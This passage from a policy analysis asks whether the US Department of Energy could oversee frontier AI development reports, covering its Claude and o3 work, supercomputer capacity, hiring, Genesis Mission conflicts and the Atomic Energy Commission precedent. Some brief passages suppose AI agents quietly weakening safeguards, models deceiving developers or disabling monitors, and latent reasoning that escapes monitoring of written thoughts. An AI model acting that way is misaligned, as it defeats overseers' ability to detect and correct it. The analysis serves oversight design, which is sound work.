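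In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology during a dispute over military uses of Claude. An NNSA spokesperson said DOE was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of Claude (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). In August, a federal district judge found the government's actions "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). A month later, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's separate decision to exclude Anthropic from military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It is unclear whether the NNSA kept testing Claude during the dispute.

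### What the nuclear work says about other skills

The Claude project shows that DOE can test a company's unfamiliar software in a secure setting, keep up as the company replaces its models, and turn secret knowledge into advice that people without clearances can use. Anthropic said that the hardest part was overcoming the differences between a national security agency and a private company. Any holder of AI reports would also have to do this.

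However, the NNSA supplied the nuclear knowledge and Anthropic did the machine learning. The agency's experts could recognize a dangerous answer about weapon design because they already knew the correct one. With a report on automated AI research, the company would know more than the government. A weapons physicist who read that AI agents carried out 60 percent of a company's research tasks would have no classified knowledge to check the figure against.

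The project was also slow by the standards of AI. The NNSA tested Claude for about a year before it began work on the classifier. A quarterly reporting system would have produced four reports in that time. Some of the delay probably came from this being the first such project, so later tests may go faster.

### A commercial model on a classified supercomputer

DOE has also held the weights of a commercial frontier model. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* said that the company would work with Microsoft and that researchers at all three weapons laboratories would share the model.

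In May 2025, OpenAI representatives came to Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, then one of the company's strongest models, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Los Alamos moved its Venado supercomputer to a classified network that summer. The laboratory's computers are not connected to the wider internet, so a remote hacker would have no direct route to the weights. OpenAI also cannot update the model remotely, so each new version would presumably have to be delivered by hand.

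Scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats among the subjects they would study with it. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, told Vox that demand was overwhelming from the start and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it." The move to the classified network cut off several unclassified research projects that were using Venado, which is one reason Los Alamos is getting two new machines. NNSA (2026) said in July that Hewlett Packard Enterprise would build them with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. One is for weapons research and the other for less sensitive science.

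Venado is good evidence that a company will trust DOE with its weights, and that DOE knows how to receive them and keep them off the internet. This experience would be useful under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which would let the Secretary of Energy demand weights from every large developer. But OpenAI provided o3 voluntarily, as a product for the laboratories to use, the month after it released the model to the public. The weights were still valuable, but the government learned nothing about o3's existence or general abilities that customers did not already know. An unreleased model would be a more tempting target for spies, and its developer would have more to lose.

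Using a model is also different from examining it. Scientists who ask o3 about plutonium learn what it can do for them, but not how OpenAI trained it or whether it would try to deceive its developers. To investigate those questions, DOE would need researchers with permission to study the weights, change the model and run experiments on it. The public descriptions of the Venado agreement cover research with the model but do not mention permission for this kind of work.

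### The laboratories' own AI research

The laboratories build AI models, most of them for science. At Los Alamos, researchers used Venado's first year to develop, among other things, a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to particular tasks) for predicting when materials will fail. Some of the useful models had only millions of parameters, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025). Leading language models have hundreds of billions or more. Small models can be excellent science, but building them teaches researchers little about the problems of a training run that occupies tens of thousands of chips for months.

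Oak Ridge has come closer to that scale. In 2023 Sajal Dash and colleagues there published *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, a study of how to train models of up to a trillion parameters on Frontier, the laboratory's largest computer. They measured how efficiently the machine ran but did not train the largest models to completion. Outsiders also train models on Frontier. According to the laboratory, Atomic Canyon, a company that serves the nuclear industry, built a model from scratch there to handle the industry's specialist vocabulary.

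A few laboratory researchers work on the same questions as the AI companies. Two Livermore scientists, Brian Bartoldson and Bhavya Kailkhura, co-wrote *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping and colleagues, 2025). The team used Frontier to train a language model with 3.5 billion parameters that can spend more computation on a hard question without writing out its reasoning. This kind of design would matter to a government reader because developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. The same two scientists worked with academics on *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2025), which describes a faster way to train language models by reinforcement learning. The team tested the method on several tasks, including automated red-teaming, which involves training one model to find prompts that make another misbehave.

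That research is close to item (b) of the invented report, the unpublished training method. The people who did it could probably understand such a method, see what was new about it and think of ways to test it. Few people at the laboratories could do this, and they have their own research to do.

DOE's work on AI security is broader, but much of it concerns particular uses. The U.S. Department of Energy's strategy lists seven facilities with AI testbeds, which are controlled environments for trying out AI systems. Researchers use one at Livermore to look for weaknesses in models that might help run the electricity grid, including whether an attacker can fool them. The NNSA has funded the Trust Calibration Maturity Model, a method for judging whether an AI system is reliable enough for tasks where mistakes would be very serious. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department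 of Energy* (2025) describes its work with Los Alamos on tests of how AI models that handle images as well as text could help scientists in a biology laboratory. Unlike a written exam, such a test can show whether a model helps somebody do an experiment.

These projects would help DOE with the safety section of an AI development report, especially where a company described tests for biological or nuclear risks. They would help less with checking whether a company's research agents are quietly weakening its safeguards. That requires studying the company's internal systems and records of its agents' actions, and the laboratories have published little work of that sort.

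### Could DOE repeat a training run?

DOE's computers are among the main reasons people suggest it for AI work. As of September 2025, it operated the three fastest supercomputers in the world, the fastest of which was El Capitan, at Livermore.

Suppose DOE wanted to repeat a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The time in days is:

10²⁶ / (chips × peak operations per second × utilization × 86,400)

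El Capitan has 44,544 AMD MI300A chips, according to Livermore. AMD lists each chip's peak speed as about 9.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. Utilization is the share of that peak that a training run achieves, which is below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Dash and colleagues reached between 32 and 38 percent on Frontier, which also uses AMD chips, so 35 percent is a reasonable guess. The last number is the number of seconds in a day.

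10²⁶ / (44,544 × 9.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 86,400) ≈ 76 days

El Capitan could therefore repeat the run in about two and a half months if it did nothing else. At 25 percent utilization it would need 106 days. With 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips perform twice as fast, it might need as few as 38 days. A run ten times larger, which is plausible for the newest models, would take about two years at the original settings. By the same formula, Venado, with its 2,560 Grace Hopper chips, would need about three and a half years for the smaller run.

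The NNSA bought El Capitan to simulate nuclear weapons and would be unlikely to give it up for 76 days. The estimate also leaves out failed attempts, earlier experiments and preparing the training data, which together can use more computing than the final run. DOE could not compete with a frontier company at training models, even on its best computer.

El Capitan drew just under 30 megawatts of electricity in the test for the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, by the research group Epoch AI (September 2026), estimates that the largest AI data centre then operating, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts for its computing equipment, about 32 times as much. The comparison is inexact because El Capitan's figure is a measurement and Colossus 2's is an estimate of capacity. The gap in AI computing is probably larger than the gap in electricity,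 because newer AI chips do more work per watt.

### Running a finished model

A government tester would rarely need to repeat a training run, because most tests only require running the finished model, which takes far less computing power.

A hypothetical model might have a trillion parameters and use 200 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. Stored at one byte per parameter, its weights would fill a terabyte. An MI300A chip has 128 gigabytes of memory, so eight chips could just hold the model and 16 would leave some working space. El Capitan has enough chips for nearly 3,000 sets of 16.

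Suppose testers ask the model 10,000 questions about nuclear weapons and it produces 10,000 tokens in response to each, including its reasoning. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for every token, so the whole test takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of the number used in the training run. Sixteen chips working at a tenth of their peak speed would finish in about seven hours.

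Tests of AI research skill take longer, because the model has to work as an agent for hours or days. A thousand such tasks at ten million tokens each would take the 16 chips a month, or 160 chips three days. The model would also need other computers to run its experiments. DOE could still run these tests with less than 1 percent of El Capitan. In practice it would use a smaller machine, and the developer might first have to adapt any software it had written for another maker's chips.

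The laboratories could also test a training method without building a frontier model. They could train pairs of small models, one with the new method and one without, and see whether the advantage grew or shrank as the models got larger. A run of 10²² operations, one ten-thousandth of the threshold, would take El Capitan about 11 minutes and Venado about three hours. The results would not be conclusive, because some methods work well in small models and fail in large ones, or the reverse. But they would show whether a company had greatly exaggerated a method's benefits, and they would give the government some idea of how much a thief would gain by stealing it.

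DOE therefore has enough computing for testing. It is shorter of people who know which tests to run.

### The distance from commercial AI

Computer scientists at the weapons laboratories used to work at the forefront of their field. Los Alamos tested the feasibility of the hydrogen bomb on one of the first electronic computers. For decades, the government paid for the most advanced machines, and industry later found other uses for them. With AI, private companies built the technology first. Aric Hagberg, who leads the computational sciences division at Los Alamos, told Vox that "for the very first time" on a large scale, "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here."

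DOE's own strategy also describes a department that has mainly used AI for specialized science. The latest projects continue in that direction. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two New Mexico laboratories will lead 13 projects in subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals under the Genesis Mission, the administration's programme to speed up science with AI. A physicist who uses AI to design a heat-resistant material learns a lot about materials and something about AI, but not how an AI company decides that a model is safe to use in its own research.

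Laboratory staff know commercial models well as users. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reported that Claude was available across Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 staff, when Trump's ban came. OpenAI's account of its collaboration with DOE describes an event at which more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and commented on the answers. People who have seen an agent make confident mistakes in their own code are likely to be somewhat suspicious of a company's claims about its agents. That helps in judging a usage figure, but it doesn't replace having seen how such figures are produced.

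Staff attitudes may matter too. Vox's reporter, who visited Los Alamos in January 2026, found staff relaxed about the dangers that dominate discussion of AI elsewhere. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said he had no personal estimate of the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe. "I don't think I've ever had that conversation," he said. A reader without strong views might judge the companies more fairly. But much of an AI development report would concern models that escape control or mislead their developers, and someone who seldom thinks about those possibilities could miss early signs of them. One visit to one laboratory is weak evidence, and staff elsewhere, such as those who study AI security at Livermore, may think differently.

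### Pay and recruitment

DOE would find it hard to hire the people it lacks. A federal official on the ordinary pay scale cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year. The contractors who run the laboratories can pay more, but they can't offer shares in a fast-growing company. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Those offers were exceptional, and Altman had reason to complain about a rival. But even an ordinary research engineer at a leading AI company can expect to earn several times a federal salary.

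Even before the recent boom, the laboratories worried about losing their computing staff. A DOE advisory committee warned in 2023 that the end of a large supercomputing project was causing anxiety and that many of its staff might leave for private companies (Taylor (2023), in *DOE labs pitch major AI R&D initiative to Congress*). They know how to keep thousands of chips working together, a skill that AI companies badly need.

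DOE says it is prioritizing hiring and keeping machine learning engineers, data scientists and cybersecurity experts. It also plans internships, fellowships and alliances with universities to recruit people early in their careers. This should help the laboratories with AI for science. But an office that reads AI development reports needs people who have already worked on large training runs, not interns, because they must be able to recognize what a company has left out.

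Some researchers care about working in the public interest as well as about pay, and a small office that saw several companies' secrets would be more interesting than most government jobs. The office might need only 10 or 20 specialists, but keeping them would be difficult because someone who had spent two years reading every company's training methods would be extremely valuable to any one of those companies. DOE would therefore need to restrict which jobs former specialists could take, which would make the posts harder to fill.

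### Who could judge each item

The three items in the invented report need different experts, and DOE has only some of them.

The best judge of item (a), the share of research tasks that AI agents did without review, would be someone who has managed research with AI agents at a frontier company, or an evaluator at an organization such as METR who has examined several such companies. They would want a random sample of the tasks, with the agents' records, and would check how the company divides its work into tasks, since splitting one job into ten easy steps would raise the percentage. A statistician from a laboratory could design the sample and notice if the method changed between reports, but few laboratory staff have the experience to decide which tasks were important.

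For item (b), the training method, DOE would want a researcher who has trained large language models. The Livermore scientists who publish on reinforcement learning and reasoning would be a good start, and they could run the small comparisons described above. They would be less able to predict how the method would behave in the company's largest models. The company's own engineers know that best, followed by former engineers. DOE might also ask one of the laboratories' security specialists how quickly a foreign developer could copy the method.

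A weapons designer at Los Alamos or Livermore should assess item (c), the answers about nuclear weapons. An AI specialist should help, because a model that gives a weak answer to a clumsy question may still give a dangerous one when questioned skilfully. The Claude tests suggest that DOE can assemble such a team.

On this division, DOE could judge item (c) with its own staff and much of item (b) with a few of its best researchers. It would need help with item (a), which is also the most typical of what an AI development report would contain.

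### Borrowing the missing expertise

A supporter of DOE could reply that no government agency has enough people who understand frontier AI, and that the department does not have to employ everyone it needs. It could borrow staff, hire outside evaluators and get the companies to explain their own reports.

Borrowing staff for a fixed period would be the quickest way to bring in knowledge. Federal law lets agencies borrow people from universities, the national laboratories and some non-profits, ordinarily for up to two years. A headquarters office could borrow the Livermore researchers or an academic who studies AI agents. The law does not cover staff from private companies, but they can help under a separate agreement. OpenAI has already arranged for some of its researchers with security clearances to advise the weapons laboratories (Particle.news, *OpenAI Partners with U.S. National Labs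 to Advance AI in National Security*).

A company's engineer could not be allowed to read a competitor's report, and even a former employee may still own shares in the old company. DOE could ask such people to train its staff in general terms, for example on how a company might count agents' tasks, without letting the trainers see any reports. It could also pay some of them to sell their shares and leave the industry for a few years, though this might be expensive.

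Outside evaluators have fewer conflicts of interest and more relevant experience. METR, for example, has already seen several companies' unreleased models. If DOE hired METR or a similar group to assess item (a), DOE's staff could concentrate on asking good questions and comparing companies' answers. The same few evaluators already work for the AI companies and for other governments, so DOE would have to compete for their time. It would also depend on their judgement until its staff learned enough to challenge it.

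Access to the company could make up for much of what DOE's readers don't know. Officials can ask the engineer who produced a figure to explain it, watch the agents at work and choose which records to inspect. This works best when the company wants to cooperate. A company with something to hide could answer each question truthfully but volunteer nothing, and an inexperienced official might not know what else to ask.

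Borrowed expertise can also disappear quickly. The NNSA and Anthropic had worked together for almost two years when a presidential order put the relationship under review because of a dispute unrelated to their nuclear tests. An office that relied on one company's engineers, or on one evaluator, could lose its ability to understand the reports just as suddenly. DOE would need a small permanent team, experienced in frontier AI, that could continue without them, and the laboratories would have to recruit most of it from outside.

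## Would the Department's weapons work and AI partnerships conflict with the role?

Both would conflict with the role, and the AI partnerships are the harder problem. DOE maintains the nuclear stockpile, so a company might fear that officials would put its safety report to military use. An office outside the NNSA could do a lot to prevent that. But DOE also builds AI models with help from the companies that would file the reports, and the few DOE researchers who could understand an unpublished training method are the same people it would want working on its own models.

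### The weapons mission

Suppose the training method in item (b) of the invented report makes AI agents much better at writing and checking scientific code. Livermore and Los Alamos use very large simulation codes to judge whether ageing warheads still work, so their staff would have an obvious use for it. DOE is already looking for ideas of this kind. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) mentions an open request for information on "Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security". An official could pass the method to the weapons programme in good faith, and might think it irresponsible to ignore it.

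Such use might be lawful, and some AI companies work with the weapons laboratories by choice, as OpenAI did when it put its o3 model on the Venado supercomputer. A company that had to file a report would not have that choice, which would matter to a company like Anthropic, whose dispute with the administration in 2026 concerned military uses of Claude. The government would also get less useful reports, because a company that expected weapons designers to read its methods would describe them as vaguely as the law allowed.

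Employees of AI companies may object to the Department's weapons work even if their employers do not. In 2018 thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The candid parts of an AI development report would have to come from engineers who work with the unreleased models, and some of them would be reluctant to write for a nuclear weapons agency.

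Foreign governments would also have doubts. British or European officials who test the same models might share less with DOE than with a civilian body. If the United States and China ever agreed to exchange information about AI development, Chinese officials would probably assume that American weapons designers were reading what they sent. But rivals have accepted weapons scientists as inspectors before. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to find out how well they could verify a treaty limiting the size of tests.

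Nuclear work could also crowd out AI oversight. A Secretary of Energy who must choose between repairing a plutonium plant and hiring another AI analyst will usually repair the plant, often rightly. The official history *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) says that DOE's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), put its military and promotional duties first, and that this gradually damaged its credibility on safety.

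A similar problem arose among the AEC's own regulators, who handled both reactor safety and the protection of nuclear material from theft. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) cites an internal AEC study that found the protection of privately held bomb material "entirely inadequate". One reason was that reactor safety got more attention. An AI office would be easy to neglect in the same way, because nobody outside would notice if it read its reports badly.

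### What weapons laboratories know about verification

A supporter of DOE could reply that the weapons laboratories also work to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Los Alamos has trained inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency for decades. Laboratory staff have also worked on how to check a claim without learning the secrets behind it, a problem similar to the one the AI reports raise.

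In 2000 Los Alamos showed Russian specialists a system with an "information barrier", which measured the plutonium in a sealed container but displayed only whether it met agreed criteria. An inspector could confirm that the container held weapons material without learning the weapon's design. DOE might adapt the idea if AI companies agreed to limits based on pretraining loss, as OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed. A sealed test could show whether a model had crossed the limit without revealing its weights or the company's data. However, an information barrier works only for checks that both sides have agreed on in advance, and most of an AI development report would need open-ended reading.

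The laboratories are also used to thinking about rare disasters. Under a long-standing US standard, if the explosive in a warhead accidentally goes off at a single point, the chance of a significant nuclear yield must be below one in a million. People who have had to prove such a figure would probably ask an AI company good questions about its evidence. They would find that evidence harder to judge, though, because physicists can calculate how a warhead behaves, but nobody has an equally reliable theory of when an AI model will deceive its developers.

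These skills make the weapons laboratories useful advisers, but DOE could put the office outside them. Because the NNSA is semi-autonomous, an office elsewhere in the department would share only DOE's top leadership with the weapons programme. Foreign governments and reluctant engineers would still be suspicious, but it would be harder for a training method to reach the weapons programme unnoticed.

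### The Genesis Mission

Moving the office out of the NNSA would bring it closer to DOE's largest AI programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025) compares it to the Manhattan Project and makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for a platform that combines supercomputers, AI models and the government's scientific data. Researchers are supposed to use the platform to train foundation models for science and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

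The order also calls for "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" and presents AI as a race for global dominance. DOE would therefore be under instructions to speed up AI while reading reports that might give reasons to slow down.

On 18 December 2025, DOE announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Such memorandums usually record an intention to cooperate and commit neither side to much. Meta was not on the list, and a company without one might wonder whether DOE would read its partners' reports as sceptically as those from other companies.

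In February 2026 DOE set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, which had about 70 members by November. A contractor, RTI International, operates the body that runs it. According to DOE, the consortium's working groups cover subjects such as developing and validating AI models. A laboratory scientist could therefore work with one company's engineers in a working group and read a competitor's report on the same day.

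The companies also supply much of the resources the mission uses. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that 11 companies had made commitments to the consortium, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Anthropic and Google also contributed. The total had risen slightly by late November, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026).

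| Source of support | Amount | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House request for DOE's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | Both chambers of Congress had rejected it |
| Senate draft for Genesis work in three DOE offices | About $468 million | Congress had not passed it |
| Participating federal agencies, about 15 in all | More than $5 billion | Agencies had committed it |
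| Companies and other industry partners | $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar help | Partners had committed it |

The partners' contribution is more than five times what the Senate draft would provide, though the comparison is rough because the contribution is mostly services rather than cash and may cover several years. Still, Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that partnerships were important because funding was limited. An official who found signs in OpenAI's report that agents had weakened a safeguard would know that confronting OpenAI might damage relations with a company that had pledged $200 million, even if the company never mentioned the money.

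Most Genesis projects would create little temptation to misuse a report. By October the mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). In one, a team led by Brookhaven National Laboratory will use AI to simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in a day. Grid engineers have no particular use for a frontier company's safety tests. But companies are involved almost everywhere. DOE required large teams applying to the main $293 million competition to include a company, and more companies than universities or laboratories took part in the first 278 awards. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported another $159 million for second-phase projects in October.

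Genesis may also compete with an AI reports office for money. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). Even if he is right, a small office without its own budget would be in a weak position to compete with the President's favoured science programme.

### DOE's own self-improving models

One part of DOE's work overlaps directly with the subject of the reports. Section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, the budget law of July 2025, required DOE to begin "seed efforts for self-improving artificial intelligence models for science and engineering", according to the copy on CustomsMobile, a legal reference site. Congress provided $150 million, available until 30 September 2026, for this and for preparing the laboratories' scientific data, according to ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025,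 Section 50404*.

DOE has given the job to the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon. Its task is to "build and deploy self-improving AI models", according to DOE's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*. ModCon shared $320 million with three other initiatives (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025).

How serious the overlap is depends on what "self-improving" means, which the Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) does not define in the published notice. The term could describe a model that suggests a new alloy, has a robotic laboratory make it, and learns from the result. That model would get better at materials science but not at AI research. The term could also describe a model that improves its own training method, which is much closer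 to the recursive self-improvement that a government would want to learn about from the reports.

Even the modest version could benefit from item (b), since a better way for a model to learn from its own results might help with alloys as well as computer code. DOE would then hold other developers' reports on a technology it was building itself. DOE does not sell AI models, but its partners do. The executive order directs DOE to set policies for commercializing the mission's inventions, so an idea that leaked from one company's report into a DOE model could end up in another company's product.

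### Could a laboratory wall off the reports?

Law firms and banks deal with such conflicts by separating the people who hold a client's secrets from colleagues who could profit from those secrets. The laboratories could do the same. They are used to need-to-know rules, so they should be able to keep a report from most of the people working on Genesis.

A harder case is someone who has a good reason to read the report and also builds models. A laboratory scientist might learn from item (b) that a company spent six months on a promising approach before finding that it failed, and a colleague at ModCon might propose the same approach a week later. If the scientist stayed silent, DOE would waste months of work, but arguing against the approach, even without giving a reason, would begin to spread the company's secret. Records of who opened which file would not reveal that leak.

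The only reliable way to prevent this conflict is to keep readers away from model development while they read the reports and for a year or two afterwards. That would be expensive for DOE and unattractive to researchers, who would have to stop the work that made them good readers. This is another reason to recruit most readers from outside the laboratories and to ask laboratory staff only narrow technical questions.

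Contracts further complicate the wall. The Department of Energy's *Sample OT and Project Agreements for DE FOA 0003612 REV1a*, a model contract for Genesis awards, leaves ownership of inventions to a separate agreement for each project, so a laboratory might have different obligations to each partner. The executive order requires common rules on vetting, cybersecurity and trade secrets, but these concern inventions that come out of the mission and outsiders who use its resources. They would not necessarily protect a report that a company filed for another purpose.

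Someone also has to decide what counts as confidential. In the notice about self-improving models, DOE asked companies to send one complete copy of their comments and one with the confidential information removed, and warned that it would "make its own determination" about which parts were confidential. This is normal procedure for public records, but the official who makes that decision for an AI development report should not work for the Genesis Mission.

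### How the Atomic Energy Commission lost its regulatory role

Congress has dealt with a similar conflict before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission to continue making weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock write that these functions "proved to be incompatible" in one agency.

At first the AEC was most concerned with promoting nuclear power, because private companies were hesitant to build reactors. In January 1955 it offered them research at the national laboratories, subsidies and a seven-year waiver of charges for using nuclear fuel. Later that year Commissioner Willard Libby warned that nuclear power could be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

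The conflict became public in 1956. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The design was complex, and engineers had little experience with it. A panel of outside experts told the AEC privately that there was too little information to be confident the reactor would be safe there. While the application was pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the panel's conclusions.

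The congressional committee that oversaw the AEC asked for the panel's report. The AEC offered it only if the committee kept it confidential, and the committee refused. The AEC also denied a copy to the governor of Michigan. In August the commissioners voted three to one for a conditional construction permit. Harold Vance, who voted for the permit, said waiting for better evidence "might delay a very important program". The utilities built the reactor, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.

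After the 1956 dispute, congressional staff considered dividing the AEC but advised against it, mainly because an agency that only regulated would have trouble recruiting qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead made the expert panel permanent by law and required the AEC to publish the panel's reports on licence applications.

Distrust grew as more companies built reactors. In 1969 two scientists at Livermore, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, argued that the permitted dose of radiation would cause 17,000 extra cancers a year if everyone in the country received it. Most radiation experts agreed with the AEC that this greatly exaggerated the danger from power plants, but in 1971 the AEC proposed cutting permitted releases by a factor of about 100. That July, a federal court said the AEC's reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act".

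In October 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that the AEC would stop fighting the industry's battles and act as "a referee", but this came too late to restore confidence. The next year the AEC began hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work in an accident. The hearings took 135 days and exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts. One critic argued that the AEC could not be trusted to regulate an industry it also promoted.

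The AEC's budget supported the critics. The Senate Committee on Government Operations calculated that in fiscal year 1969 the AEC spent $9 million on regulation, 3.8 percent of its combined budget for regulating and developing civilian reactors. By 1974 the amount had risen to $54 million, or 14 percent. The committee called the regulatory division "weak and undernourished". Its one laboratory was worth $1.7 million, while the AEC's technical facilities as a whole were worth $9.7 billion.

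By then both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted a separate regulator. After the 1973 oil embargo, President Nixon hoped that one would license plants faster. President Ford signed the law splitting the AEC on 11 October 1974, and its two successors opened the following January. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) explains that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) became the regulator, while the Energy Research and Development Administration took the rest and became part of DOE in 1977. The weapons programme went to the research agency, after the Senate committee had proposed a one-year study of whether to move it to the Defense Department. DOE therefore descends from the part of the AEC that kept the weapons work and the promotion of nuclear power. In a blog post, the NRC (2014) credited the split with "ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry".

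### How far the comparison holds

The AEC decided whether a company could build and run a reactor. An office that only received reports on AI development would have no licence to grant, so companies would gain less by influencing it, and a lenient official could do less harm. This is the best reason to think DOE could manage a conflict that the AEC could not.

But much of the 1956 dispute was about information. The AEC had a report it did not like and kept it from people who needed it. An AI office could do the same even if it had no licensing power. It could accept a weak explanation for a jump in item (a), the share of research tasks that no human reviewed, or take months to warn Congress about it. It could also classify its own analysis when doing so would mainly spare a Genesis partner embarrassment.

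DOE wants AI companies to succeed, but it is also building models that could use their secrets. This gives it a motive that was unusual in the AEC's dealings with the utilities, because the AEC wanted them to succeed and was not trying to sell electricity itself. KMS Fusion is a closer parallel because its regulator was also its competitor.

The recruitment argument from 1956 is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear power in 1974. By then the AEC had 1,400 regulatory staff who could move to a new agency. The government has no comparable group of AI specialists to transfer, and a completely separate body would have as much trouble as DOE hiring them.

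Independence also does not guarantee good oversight. Walker and Wellock point out that the AEC's regulators often imposed strict requirements over the industry's objections, and the accident at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, four years after the NRC took over. The AEC's conflict of interest damaged public trust at least as much as safety. A DOE office could assess every report fairly and still find that few people believed its reassurances.

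The comparison would become much closer if Congress later let the same office decide whether a company could train or use a model. Under S. 2938, DOE would draft licensing plans, so this could happen gradually. Congress could reduce the risk by stating at the start that any power to approve or stop a model must go to a different body.

### Possible safeguards

Congress could begin by forbidding DOE to use the reports in weapons design, in training or improving its own models, or in negotiating what the government pays for AI. A clear ban would deter most officials and give a company grounds to complain, but it would be hard to enforce against someone who borrowed an idea without copying a document.

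Such a ban might also fail in a crisis. US law normally forbids the Census Bureau to share people's answers, but Congress suspended that protection during the Second World War, and in 1943 the bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington. A government that believed it was losing an AI race to China might be similarly tempted to open the reports to weapons designers. This is another reason to read training methods at the company, so that DOE has no copies to misuse.

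A bar on sharing reports with weapons and procurement staff needs exceptions. Weapons designers have to see item (c), the model's answers about nuclear weapons, but they don't need the rest of the report. Procurement is a harder case. If a report showed that a model had been disabling its monitors, and Livermore was about to install that model on a classified network, a strict bar would prevent the office from warning the laboratory. Congress could let one named official pass on a brief safety warning, without the company's methods or figures, and require that official to record the warning and tell the company.

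Access logs would help to enforce these rules if someone outside the office checked them. The checker could see that a weapons physicist had opened item (b), or that a reader had downloaded every company's file in one night. But the logs would not record what readers said in conversation, so DOE would still need to keep readers out of model development.

DOE already has a separate office, the Energy Information Administration, that collects compulsory reports from oil, gas and electricity companies, although the rest of the department promotes some of those industries. By law its head can gather, analyse and publish information without the approval of any other DOE official. An AI office with the same protection could send its findings to Congress even if the Secretary or the leaders of the Genesis Mission disliked them. It should have its own budget line and accept no computing or free services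 from the companies that report to it.

The office would still be part of a department whose Secretary is responsible for both nuclear weapons and the Genesis Mission. The Secretary could ask the White House for a smaller budget for the office, and the President could replace its head. The 1974 reformers did not think internal separation was enough for a regulator. The Senate committee wanted the new nuclear commission to have its own research staff and guaranteed access to the research agency's information, so that it would not have to rely on the promoters' experts.

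An outside inspector could partly make up for this weakness. DOE's inspector general could examine the logs and test whether the wall worked. But the President can dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed DOE's in January 2025 along with more than a dozen others. GAO would be harder to pressure because it works for Congress. Its auditors could check who had read the reports and whether the office had passed on serious warnings, but they would need help to judge whether the office had understood the reports.

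That help could come from a small panel of outside AI specialists, modelled on the one the AEC ignored in 1956. Its members would need to give up financial ties to AI companies and sign nondisclosure agreements. They could read a sample of reports each year and tell Congress where they disagreed with the office. Congress should give the panel the right to report to it directly, since in 1956 the committee learned of the experts' doubts only because one commissioner chose to reveal them.

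## Could the Department share the task with other agencies?

The Department would probably have to share the task. In 2026 the government gave other agencies most of the work of testing AI models and hearing from their developers, and gave DOE only a small part. These arrangements deal mainly with hacking and accidents, so no agency yet receives a full report on AI development. Congress could still divide the job of receiving such reports in several ways.

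### Executive Order 14409

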